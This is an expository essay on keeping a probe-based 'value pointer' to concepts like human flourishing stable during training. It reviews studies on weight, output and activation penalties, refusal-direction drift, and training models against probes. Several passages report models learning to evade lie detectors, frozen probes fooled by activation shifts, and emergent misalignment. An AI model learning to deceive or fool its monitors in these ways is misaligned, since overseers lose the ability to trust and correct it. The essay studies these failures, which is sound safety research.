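The number λ sets the strength of the penalty on change. Suppose that moving flourishing lives by m units along the toy network's first number lowers the loss on a new task by 2m, and that the penalty is m², multiplied by λ. The total loss is lowest at m = 1/λ, so with λ = 10 the lives move by 0.1. A larger λ would keep them closer to their old position, but never exactly there.

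The penalty also needs a fixed reference. If engineers measured m from the latest version of the network and the pressure continued, the lives would move another 0.1 each round. After 20 rounds they would have moved 2 units, the whole distance between flourishing and miserable lives.

### Penalizing changes in the weights

A classic method from 2016 penalizes changes in the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced it as elastic weight consolidation, by analogy with the way mammalian brains seem to protect connections that store earlier learning. The penalty is

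½ Σ Ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the old value of the i-th weight and Ωᵢ is its importance. To calculate Ωᵢ, engineers measure how fast the log-probability of the right answer changes with that weight, square the result and average it over examples of the old task.

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, found that this formula underestimates the importance of the weights behind what the network has learned best. In the last layer, the importance of a weight is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. This factor is 0.01 at p = 0.9 but only 0.000001 at p = 0.999. If a network had learned every stored example about flourishing that well, training could greatly change the weights that carry the concept while the penalty stayed near zero, and the pointer would fail.

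Their repair reverses the sign of the logits while calculating importance. With two possible answers, a probability of 0.999 becomes 0.001 and the factor rises to almost 1. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) offers a more general repair that gives each example the same weight, regardless of how well the network fits it. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, an image-recognition benchmark, by 2.00 percentage points over the ordinary method (95% interval 0.93 to 3.07).

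Wiest also shows how to build such a penalty for any smooth quantity that engineers want to preserve. They could choose the pointer's own score:

½ × average of (gᵢ·δ)²

Here δ is the change in all the weights, and gᵢ is the gradient of the pointer's score on the i-th stored example, which measures how the score responds to small changes in each weight. Wiest's method preserves the loss rather than a pointer, so this version is untested. It would also be reliable only near the old weights. For example, if a score varied as 1 − δ² with the change in one weight, its gradient would be zero at the old weights. The penalty would then be zero for any change, including a change of 2, which would take the score from +1 to −3.

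### Penalizing changes in the outputs

Distillation from the old model leaves the weights free and penalizes differences in what the network predicts:

average over chosen inputs x of KL(old outputs for x, new outputs for x)

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared this penalty with one on activations as ways to prevent emergent misalignment. This happens when a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of narrow bad behaviour and asked it general questions. They also trained it on two harmless tasks to see whether the penalties interfered with learning. Each figure comes from a single run.

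| Training data and measure | No penalty | Penalty on outputs | Penalty on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code: misaligned answers | 4.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Bad legal advice: misaligned answers | 25.3% | 2.2% | 26.8% |
| Bad medical advice: misaligned answers | 19.8% | 1.6% | 20.2% |
| Bad security advice: misaligned answers | 26.3% | 2.0% | 24.4% |
| Algebra with the operators swapped: correct answers | 30–38% | 0–1% | 29–38% |
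| Questions in Faroese: correct answers | 41.6% | 44.6% | 39.5% |

The output penalty removed about nine tenths of the misalignment, but it also made the swapped algebra impossible to learn, because that task requires answers to which the old model assigned very low probability. An AGI would have to learn many things to which its earlier version assigned low probability. Engineers can reduce this problem by carefully choosing the inputs on which the penalty applies. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, for instance, applies its output penalty only to a fixed pool of harmless exchanges.

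But the fewer inputs the penalty covers, the more the network can change without raising it. Suppose the stored inputs are a thousand questions about friendship, work and health, and the new network answers all of them exactly as before. The penalty is zero, but if none of the questions concerns sedatives, the network may now treat the drugged town as flourishing. The penalty can also miss coordinate drift, even if the stored inputs cover everything, because swapping two neurons along with their weights doesn't change any output.

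In recent work on distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra help in its prompt, such as feedback on an earlier attempt. Training moves the unaided model's predictions towards the teacher's. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that this taught a model to code better with less damage to its other abilities than a standard reinforcement-learning method did. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), published six months later, found the method strong for specializing a model but fragile for continual learning. Scores on other tasks are weak evidence about a pointer anyway, because a network can keep giving right answers after a concept behind them has changed.

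### Right answers from the wrong concept

In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) built tasks in which this happens. Their networks assign a concept to each picture and pass the concepts to a fixed rule that computes the answer. In one task, the pictures show handwritten digits, and the rule adds them. The training data includes the correct sums but doesn't label the digits.

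At first the network sees only four sums: 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. Reading each digit correctly gives the right totals, but so does this reading:

| Digit in the picture | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the network takes it for | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The four sums become 1 + 5, 5 + 5, 3 + 7 and 5 + 7, which all give the correct totals. If the network reads a 6 as t, the four equations determine how it reads the other digits, and those readings all stay between 0 and 9 for any t from 1 to 6. Only t = 6 is correct, so five of these six readings are wrong. The mistake shows up only with a new combination such as 2 + 4. The network above would read this as 3 + 5 and answer 8.

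Marconato and colleagues call such a solution a reasoning shortcut. Continual learning can also introduce one after the network has learned the right concepts. In their example, a network learns to judge whether two objects have the same colour. It first trains on grey and red objects and learns both colours correctly. When it then trains on green and blue objects, it can reuse those two concepts, one for green and the other for blue. It still answers every old and new question correctly, but if it uses the same concept for red and green, it will judge a red object and a green object to be the same colour.

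The standard defences preserve answers, so they cannot rule this out. Dark experience replay stores old examples with the old model's outputs and trains the new model to reproduce them. In a digit task designed to have no shortcuts, a network trained with replay read 81% of the digits correctly by the end, compared with 7% with no protection and 8% with elastic weight consolidation. In two tasks that allowed shortcuts, replay ended with concept accuracy of roughly 20% to 50% and got only 10% to 30% of new combinations right, even when the researchers labelled some of the concepts during training.

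Their alternative, COOL, also replays the concepts. For each stored example, it keeps the probabilities q that the old network gave to each concept and penalizes the difference from the new probabilities p:

α × KL(p, q) − β × log(probability of the right answer)

α and β set the weight of each part. COOL raised concept accuracy by about 30 percentage points in one shortcut task and 60 in the other, compared with replaying outputs alone. It needed concept labels for only 1% of the training examples, or about 30 examples per task for the digits and 12 for the objects. The labels are necessary because replay preserves whatever the old network predicted, including its mistakes.

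These networks give every concept a named slot, and a fixed rule connects the slots to the answer. A language model has neither, so a small number of labels may not be enough for it. But the same failure can probably happen. An AGI trained to reproduce its past decisions could match every one of them while valuing only whether people say they are content.

### Penalizing changes in the activations

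If right answers can rest on a changed concept, engineers might hold the internal activity still instead. Feature distillation adds the penalty

‖h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖²

for chosen inputs x, often with the vectors of several layers joined together. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023) proposed a version called LDIFS, after finding that fine-tuned models lost the ability to recognize concepts unrelated to their new task.

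Kaczér and colleagues used LDIFS as their activation penalty and applied it to every fifth layer. It did almost nothing to reduce emergent misalignment, but it hardly affected how well the model learned the swapped algebra either. The penalty may therefore have been too weak at the strength they chose to restrict the network much. The results depended heavily on such settings, so they don't show that a stronger activation penalty would fail.

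One pointer can fail completely even when the penalty is small. Suppose an activation vector has 4,096 numbers, each with an average square of 1, and flourishing lives move from 3 to 1 on the number that the pointer reads. The penalty for this move is 4, about 0.1% of the vector's squared length of roughly 4,096. But the pointer now gives flourishing lives −1, the score that miserable lives used to have.

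Raising λ until it heavily penalizes such moves can stop the network from learning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) held one layer's activations close to their earlier values during fine-tuning. Models whose representation already suited the task could still learn it, but the others could not fit it at all. The method also reset its reference activations periodically, so it limited how fast the representation moved but not how far. For a pointer, that would allow the slow drift of 0.1 per round.

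A more selective penalty would protect particular concepts and leave the rest of the activity free to change. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) studies CLIP, which matches images with text. Ordinary fine-tuning erased about 80% of the features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the original model. Averaging the old and new weights preserved only 43% of them. The paper therefore adds a loss that limits drift and gives engineers some control over how the features change. *Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest* (2026) also reports that models retain more of their earlier abilities with a penalty that applies only to selected concepts.

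### Holding one direction still

The most selective version protects a single direction. *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, which tracked how far the direction for refusing harmful requests drifts during fine-tuning, also tested a way to stop it. For every layer and every token of the training answers, the method records how far the activation vector reaches along the original refusal direction v, then penalizes any change:

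Σ |v·h_new − v·h_old|

This is very close to what a value pointer needs. If v is the pointer's w, the penalty measures exactly how much the pointer's score has changed.

The researchers fine-tuned three chat models on about 17,000 examples of reasoning and ordinary dialogue, then tried six sets of harmful requests, four of them disguised by jailbreaks. An attack counted as a success if the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The table shows the average success rate.

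| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| No penalty | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Mild penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty at the start, then none | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Strong penalty at the start, plus 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

With each of these penalties, the models' accuracy on reasoning problems stayed within one percentage point of their accuracy without a penalty. A strong penalty throughout training made the models safer than a mild one but reduced their reasoning accuracy. The researchers therefore applied the strong penalty only at the start, when the direction drifts fastest. That suits a single round of fine-tuning. In a system that keeps learning, the direction might start drifting fast again whenever the system's experience changed, and engineers would have to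 notice and restore the strong penalty each time.

The method also reduced the drift itself, measured by cosine similarity to the original direction. Applying the penalty to every layer worked better than applying it only to the last. The attack success rate for Llama 2 was 28.8% with the penalty on every layer and 48.3% with it on the last layer alone. Drift in one layer feeds into the next, so a penalty on the last layer applies only after drift has built up in the earlier ones.

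The safety examples matter because the penalty acts only on the training data. Ordinary instructions are nearly all harmless and lie on one side of the refusal direction, so they give little information about what happens to harmful ones. On Llama 2, training on the same 1,000 examples without the penalty gave a success rate of 35.3%, so the examples and the penalty each contributed.

The toy network shows how the penalty can fail completely when the training data is one-sided. Suppose the second number is 0 for every training text, and training changes the first number from h₁ to h₁ − 2h₂. This doesn't change either number for any training text, so the penalty is zero. But flourishing lives go from (3, 1) to (1, 1), and the pointer's score for them falls from +1 to −1.

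Protecting a single direction may also not be enough. *RefusalGuard* (2026) models refusal as a cone, a region of activation space built from several directions. Fine-tuning can move the activations for harmful requests out of the cone, concentrate them near its edge or change the cone's shape. If health, friendship and freedom contribute to flourishing along different directions, a penalty on changes to their combined score would allow a loss of freedom offset by a gain in health.

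### Training the network to keep a concept readable

Dingeto's method, RECAP, doesn't hold any activity still. It trains the network so that chosen content stays readable, wherever the network puts it. During training, linear heads (small readouts that work like probes) try to predict known facts from the activity at one layer, and their error becomes part of the loss:

total loss = language-modelling loss + λ × head loss

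Training adjusts both the heads and the network. The facts come from outside the network, so the network cannot reduce the head loss by changing what counts as correct. Dingeto first tried this on the small networks trained on invented stories. Newly fitted probes could then read the chosen details perfectly in all five runs.

The larger test used Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights. The heads read the sixth layer and predicted which of a set of common words had appeared in the last 64 tokens, or which word was eight tokens back. Dingeto then discarded the heads and fitted new probes, because a head trained with a network could rely on quirks that no other probe would detect.

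| Words the heads covered | Head loss | λ | AUC of a fresh probe | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.77–0.80 | – |
| 8 | Plain | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.047 |
| 64 | Plain | 1.0 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.064 |
| 64 | Balanced | 0.1 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.010 |
| 512 | Balanced | 1.0 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.14–0.20 |

The table lists the rise in the language-modelling loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. A rise of 0.010 nats lowers that probability by about 1% on average, and a rise of 0.20 lowers it by 18%. The smallest rise in the table was too close to zero to measure reliably over three runs. Keeping 64 words readable therefore barely raised the loss, but keeping 512 readable in vectors of 768 numbers raised it noticeably.

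A plain head loss failed with 512 words. The loss fell, but fresh probes could not read the words from the activity. Most of the words were rare, and a head can predict a rare word's absence almost perfectly without using the activity. For a word that appears in 1% of passages, a head that always predicts 1% has a loss of 0.056 nats, which is 92% lower than the 0.69 for a head that always predicts 50%, yet it still cannot distinguish one passage from another. Dingeto fixed this by giving the rare positive cases more weight. A head for flourishing would need the same weighting, since most text isn't about anybody's life going well.

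Dingeto's other objective, which used no outside facts, did worse. It pulled activity towards a reconstruction from a written description, and it erased content at every strength he tried. This can happen because a description may leave out what distinguishes two cases. If the network represents a free flourishing life as (3, 1, 1) and a coerced one as (3, 1, −1), but the descriptions never mention coercion, the best reconstruction of both is (3, 1, 0). The network can then reduce its loss to zero by moving both lives to that point, which erases the difference between them. A penalty that compares activity with stored vectors from the old network doesn't have this defect, because its targets are fixed.

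RECAP keeps a concept readable by some pointer, but not necessarily the old one. In the first toy example of coordinate drift, flourishing lives move from (3, 1) to (1, 3). The head can keep its loss at zero by changing its weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but a separately stored pointer still fails. Engineers would have to refit that pointer or attach the value to the head itself, which would then follow the concept much as Dreamer's reward predictor does.

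Removing the heads also ends the protection. Dingeto continued training the 64-word model on new text without them and fitted new probes at intervals. For the two groups of words the heads had covered, the AUC fell from 0.98 and 0.99 to 0.83 and 0.85 within 250 steps, and to 0.79 and 0.81 after 2,000, almost the level of a model that never had heads. Because the probes were refitted each time, the drop means the network had lost linearly readable information, and a realignment map could not have restored it.

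Using the heads at every tenth step slowed the decline. After 2,000 steps, the probes for the presence of words still had AUCs of 0.85 and 0.90, but this kept only about 37% and 55% of the improvement that the heads had produced. Dingeto's description of this as most of the protection fits the results for the word eight tokens back better, since fresh probes still identified it 89% of the time.

This upkeep is easy when the labels record which words appear in a text, because a program can produce unlimited labels. For human flourishing, a person or another model has to judge each passage, and even the reduced schedule applied the heads to 12,800 passages in 2,000 steps. Engineers could reuse a smaller set of labelled passages, but the network might then memorize them instead of keeping the concept readable in general.

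The benefit did not spread to other content either. When probes were tested on catching false claims about which words a text contained, RECAP gave no advantage for words the heads had not covered (AUC was 0.66 with RECAP and 0.70 without it). If the labels for flourishing never distinguished free lives from coerced ones, the heads would not train the network to keep that difference readable.

As with refitting, a probe that reads a concept successfully may be reading something the network doesn't use. When Dingeto replaced the activity at the layer the heads read, the model's behaviour changed by only about 0.003.

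## What happens when the pointer itself steers the training?

In most of the studies so far, concepts moved as a side effect of training for something else. When the pointer is itself a training goal, training may reward anything that raises its reading. The reading can rise because the system has brought about more of what the concept stands for, or because the network now represents the same situation differently.

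Suppose the toy network writes plans, and training adjusts its weights to raise the pointer's score, s = h₁ − 2, for the lives each plan leads to. At first, the plans lead to miserable lives at (1, 1), which score −1. Training could teach the network to write plans that lead to flourishing lives at (3, 1), which score +1. But it could also add 2 to the first number of every activation vector. The network would then write the same plans but place the miserable lives at (3, 1), which also score +1. Training may well find this second solution first, because it only requires changing one constant, while the first requires learning how to make lives go better.

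### Training a model against its own probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, published in September 2026, tested how serious this problem is by using probes as the only signal of what counts as harmful. The researchers started with two models that comply with harmful requests. One was a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal behaviour removed, and the other was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which lacks such safeguards. They fitted probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers, so that a positive score z meant "harmful". They then trained each model for up to 50 steps:

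1. The model answers eight harmful and eight harmless prompts.
2. The probe scores the activation vector at layer 19 for every token of the answers.
3. The researchers calculate a loss from these scores and adjust the model's weights to reduce it.
4. They update the probe or leave it alone, depending on the experiment.

The loss was

average of max(0, 1 + z) + β × KL(original outputs, new outputs)

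A token with a score of 2 contributes 3 to the average, one with a score of −0.5 contributes 0.5, and one at −1 or below contributes nothing. The first term therefore pushes each token's score down until it reaches −1, which is a small margin inside the harmless side of the probe's boundary. The second term is an output penalty on ordinary harmless exchanges, with a weight β of 4 for Llama and 16 for Mistral.

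The researchers compared three ways of treating the probe. A frozen probe never changed. After each change to the model, they trained a continuously updated probe further from its current weights, using the new model's representations of the stored answers. In the retrained regime, they discarded the probe after each change and fitted a new one from scratch.

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 in every case. Training had moved the scores of harmful and harmless answers together to the harmless side of the boundary, much like adding a constant in the toy network. The concept itself survived this coordinate drift, which the pointer had caused. Freshly fitted probes separated harmful from harmless answers with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

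An updated probe learns the boundary's new position, so shifting all the activity brings no lasting gain. For each run, the researchers selected the version with the lowest harmfulness that kept at least 95% of the original model's general ability. They then gave it 40 new harmful requests. The table shows the harmfulness scores for a single linear probe and for a set of 16 non-linear probes, which flags a token if any of the 16 probes flags it.

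| Probe during training | Mistral, one probe | Mistral, 16 probes | Llama, one probe | Llama, 16 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No probe training | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Retrained from scratch | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Probes retrained from scratch worked about as well as continuously updated ones on these requests, and the researchers conclude that refitting the probe at all matters most. Retrained probes did somewhat worse under attack. When an attacker supplied the opening words of a compliant answer, harmfulness was 0.12 to 0.27 with retrained probes and 0.01 to 0.14 with continuously updated ones, compared with more than 0.70 before training. Some later layers also became harder to read when probes were retrained, although the best fresh probes still had an AUC of at least 0.84.

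In both regimes, the linear probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees within 50 steps. A 90-degree turn makes the original pointer useless, so engineers who refitted it only occasionally would do so too late.

The researchers also trained a reasoning model, Qwen3-14B, against continuously updated probes for dishonesty. They tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. Told to write an article proving that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, the original model invented suppressed records and whistleblowers, while a trained version objected that the animal was real. The share of honest results rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear probes. With only 100 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.1, so the ranking of the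 three kinds of probe is uncertain.

### What updating did not secure

The models trained with continuously updated probes openly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked how to make a bomb, one version of Llama gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Other answers looked compliant but contained nothing usable. Many, especially from Mistral, became repetitive or nearly empty text.

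All these answers can satisfy the loss, because a low score means only that an answer isn't harmful. If a refusal, a recipe and a page of repeated words all score −1, the score does not steer training toward the refusal. The honesty experiment did not have this problem, and its answers remained coherent. One likely reason is that Qwen already gave honest answers when asked plainly, so a good alternative was already available. The other two models had little or no tendency to refuse.

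A pointer to flourishing would leave the same gap. In the toy network, (3, 1) and (3, 50) both score +1, even if (3, 50) corresponds to no life anyone would recognize. The loss in the experiment stopped rewarding further movement once a token had passed the margin, but a planner looking for the highest possible score would have no such stopping point. The researchers also tried a loss that keeps rewarding movement past the margin and got similar results, but a run of 50 steps is short.

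The labelled examples stayed the same throughout, which kept the pointer tied to harm while its coordinates changed. If the researchers had instead used the probe's own latest scores as labels, the probe could have shifted with the activity as it crossed the boundary and ended up classifying everything as harmless.

But the labelled set didn't include the answers the model wrote during training. If the model had discovered a kind of harmful answer unlike any in that set, refitting would not have taught the probe to recognize it. A separate language model judged the final answers and found little harm, so this probably didn't happen on a large scale. A system that kept learning for years would have much more opportunity to find such cases, and there would be no reliable judge of flourishing to catch them.

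The improvement also disappeared under later training. The researchers fine-tuned the trained Llama models on 400 harmless conversations, without any probe. The harmfulness of the version trained with 16 continuously updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while that of the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, which still had its normal safety training, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that new training easily overrides the small correction from probe training. If a value pointer had shaped an AGI's behaviour in this way, engineers might have to include the pointer in every later round of training.

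### Using the score as a reward

In those experiments, training calculated how each weight affected the activation vector and changed the weights to move that vector. For a linear probe, the update from one token that has not yet reached the margin is proportional to

−∂z/∂θ = −w·∂h/∂θ

where θ stands for the model's weights. Reinforcement learning usually handles a score differently. It treats the score as a reward R for a finished text and makes well-rewarded texts more likely:

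R × ∂ log p(text)/∂θ

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review of work on training with internal signals, stresses this difference, citing a proof by Taufeeque and colleagues. The second formula has no term for how the activity affects the probe, so training can raise the reward only by changing what the model writes, and any change in its activity is a side effect. This doesn't make the reward safe, since several studies have found that models can learn to evade monitors while keeping the behaviour those monitors were meant to catch.

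Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, looked for the conditions that decide between the two outcomes. They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. A probe trained on 5% of the data then flagged suspected lies in the rest. In their scheme, a truthful answer was worth 1, a lie that the probe caught −1, and a lie that it missed 2. If the probe catches a share t of lies, a randomly chosen lie is worth on average

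−1 × t + 2 × (1 − t) = 2 − 3t

This is less than the value of the truth whenever the probe catches more than a third of lies. At t = 0.57, a random lie is worth 0.29. But a model that Cundy and Gleave trained with a probe of that quality lied in 93% of its answers. It must have learned which lies the probe was likely to miss, because random lies would have been worth less than the truth. With a probe that caught 95% of lies, the trained model lied in 8% of its answers.

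Those models learned by GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which a model tries several answers to each question and learns from their rewards. At detection rates below about 70%, GRPO led to deception rates above 85%. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs instead, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. Under GRPO with a probe that caught about 70% of lies, increasing the penalty for departing from an honest reference model also reduced deception towards zero.

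The probe in this experiment only labelled stored answers, so the model could not have made it mislabel them by changing its own activity. Even a pointer whose coordinates never drift can therefore misdirect training if it makes mistakes and the learner can search for them.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, got a more favourable result by giving the pointer a fixed network to read. To make Gemma-3-12B-IT produce fewer false claims, they used one set of probes to find doubtful claims in its answers, and the model then chose whether to maintain, retract or correct each one. A second set scored the retractions and corrections to produce the rewards. During training, this second set read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the text, so changes to the trained model's own activity could affect the reward only by changing what it wrote.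 They also multiplied the probe's score by ratings for legibility and relevance, which guards against the kind of broken text that the harmfulness probes had allowed.

The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, but most of that did not come from a change in how the model answered by default:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unprompted | 10 |
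| Corrections inserted during an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve the false claims themselves | 13 |

The untrained model already achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections. The full system also chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The result is good evidence that probe scores can guide learning, but the 10 points better measure how training changed the model's ordinary answers. An outside model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the probes could have learned some of its mistakes without lowering the score.

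The pointer still worked well after 360 training steps. Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to pick the best corrections, with the probes reading either the frozen copy or the trained model, and the success rates were almost the same. They checked only one training run and caution that more training could change the result.

### The dispute over training on internal signals

Many safety researchers think developers should not do any of this. *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), by Zvi Mowshowitz, makes the best-known case. Developers inspect a model's internal workings to find out when it is misbehaving. Mowshowitz argues that if they also train on what they find, the model will learn to defeat the inspection, and they will lose it when they need it most. He concludes that they should train only on final outputs. Eliezer Yudkowsky had similarly argued in 2022 that training against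 a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect" (quoted in Byrnes, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, 2026).

The argument became more heated in February 2026, when critics attacked Goodfire, the company whose researchers wrote *Features as Rewards*. The forum post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* called its work an instance of the forbidden technique. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* describes the company's aim as using interpretability to find out what a model would learn from its data and then changing what it learns.

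Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended such research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He argues that all training optimises for an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. He sees no fundamental reason to accept this when the stand-in is based on behaviour but not when it is based on internal activity, and thinks the question has to be answered by experiment. Some goals, such as doing something for the right reasons, may also be easier to specify using a model's internals. He does not claim that developers should already use these methods on their most advanced models.

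Nanda was more worried about probes that developers regularly retrain than about frozen ones. If a model learns to fool a frozen probe, developers can probably fit a new one. But if they keep refitting the probe and training against it, they may end up with a model that no probe can read. He also expected retraining to make the method more effective.

The September experiments support his expectation about effectiveness, and the loss he feared was small. After training against continuously updated probes, fresh linear probes detected harmfulness with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 and dishonesty with 0.98 to 0.99, close to the values before training. Wehner and Fritz (2025) had found something similar for toxicity in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. These results count against the strongest form of Mowshowitz's argument, that training on a signal always destroys it, but they don't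 rule out a gradual loss over thousands of steps.

Another objection, from a commenter on Nanda's essay, was that if developers train on internal activity and the warning signs disappear, they may have nothing independent left to check, whereas after training on behaviour they can still check the internal activity. The commenter also expected companies to adopt a useful method without first showing that their monitors would still work. The review of the dispute accepts that independent checks are needed and adopts a rule from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that some measures must be kept out of training and must not be closely related to the ones used in it.

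Engineers therefore cannot use the same value pointer both to steer the system and to verify that the system is pursuing the intended value. They would need a second pointer, preferably at another layer and fitted to different examples. If they fitted both to the same labelled examples of lives, both could track stated contentment instead of flourishing, and agreement between them would be weak evidence that the system is pursuing the intended value.

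### A planning agent with a separate value function

In the same 2026 essay, Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz that straightforward training of this kind is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. But he thinks a brain-like system could avoid the most obvious failure of such training, because separate algorithms update the system's world model and its desires, so rewards do not directly change the activity that the value function takes as input.

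If this separation holds, the easy solution from the toy network is unavailable. Adding 2 to the first number of every vector would raise the value assigned to miserable lives, but it would not improve any prediction, so nothing in the world model's training favours it. The failure of the frozen probes depended on a direct path from the score to the activity, so it should not occur in such a system. It could occur in an agent built from a language model, where the same weights hold both what the system knows and how it acts. Even there, the path exists only if engineers train through the pointer, as in the September experiments, rather than using its score only as a reward for finished texts.

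Mistakes in the pointer would still matter. In a correction to his essay, Byrnes describes a system with a deception detector connected to its reward. If the system already has a plan for deceiving people without setting off the detector, and happens to try it, the reward will teach the system to repeat the plan. If a plan only partly avoids the detector, the system may improve it gradually. Cundy and Gleave's lying models show how far this kind of selection can go.

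A planner can exploit such mistakes without further training. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) examined Octo, a network that controls a robot, in simulation. The researchers found internal features associated with successful actions and used them to choose among candidate movements. The chosen movements had much higher feature scores than random ones, but the robot completed its task in only one of four trials, the same as with random choice. Without this selection step, it succeeded in three of four. Four trials are too few to measure the harm, but they show that a planner can substantially raise an internal reading without getting closer to its goal.

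The safeguards that worked on language models would be harder to apply to a planning agent. The probes had to be refitted after every small change to the model, and a planner can search through thousands of plans between two refits. Penalties for departing from earlier behaviour also helped in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, and probably in the September one. But a penalty strong enough to keep an AGI close to familiar behaviour would rule out many of the new plans that make it useful.

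Byrnes also warns that desires can affect beliefs indirectly. A person who feels bad on hearing about a famine may stop reading the news. Their concept of suffering has not changed, but it comes to mind less often and has less influence on what they do. An AGI whose value fell whenever it thought about miserable lives could similarly learn to direct its attention elsewhere.

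## What if the concept changes, and not only where it is stored?

The toy network's concept of flourishing plainly changed in error when the network started grouping the town of drugged residents with the flourishing lives. But a concept can also change because the system has learned something true, and then it is less clear whether the value should stay attached to the old concept or move to the new one.

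An agent's ontology is the set of things and states it uses to describe the world. If the agent replaces its ontology, a goal stated in the old terms may no longer have a clear meaning. Peter de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He imagines an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its classical physics defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects. The Alignment Forum's *ontological crisis* gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild a set of goals that depended on that faith.

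### Four ways a concept can change

A concept can widen, as in Herd and colleagues' example of "pets" coming to include cows. Suppose further learning widens the concept this way in an AGI that protects pets. Whether it should now protect cows depends on why pets deserved protection. If the reason was that people live with them and love them, dairy cows don't qualify. If the reason was that pets can suffer, cows always qualified and the old concept was too narrow. The pointer doesn't contain the reason, because it stores only which activity to value.

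People often approve of the widening of a concept after it has happened. In the AXRP podcast interview *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, sees a fairly straight line from the statement that "all men are created equal" to votes for women, though its authors did not intend that result. But later approval is weak evidence that the change was justified, because people who hold the wider concept will judge the change by that concept either way.

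A concept can also split when features that used to occur together no longer do. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. A stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always went together, so the definition could use any of them. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police AI with the old concept would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

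In that case, nearly everyone agrees that the value should follow the brain. Temperature is a harder case. Armstrong says the old concept has two direct descendants, the quantity physicists measure and the feeling of being hot or cold. A metal bench and a wooden one can have the same temperature, but on a winter morning the metal one feels colder. A system told to keep people warm should follow the feeling, while one told to keep vaccines cold should follow the physical quantity.

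Splitting a concept is formally easy. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (2018) represents a concept as a region of space and cuts it at any chosen point along any dimension. Both parts are valid concepts, and together they make up the original. A system could divide a concept that covered both dogs and cats this way, but the value attached to the original concept does not determine which value to attach to either part.

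When two concepts merge, their values can conflict. Suppose someone values the morning star at 10 and the evening star at 0, then learns that both are the planet Venus. The new value could be 10, 0 or something in between. It should be 10 if they loved the object itself. But if they loved the sight of a bright point before sunrise, they can keep both values, enjoying Venus at dawn and ignoring it at dusk.

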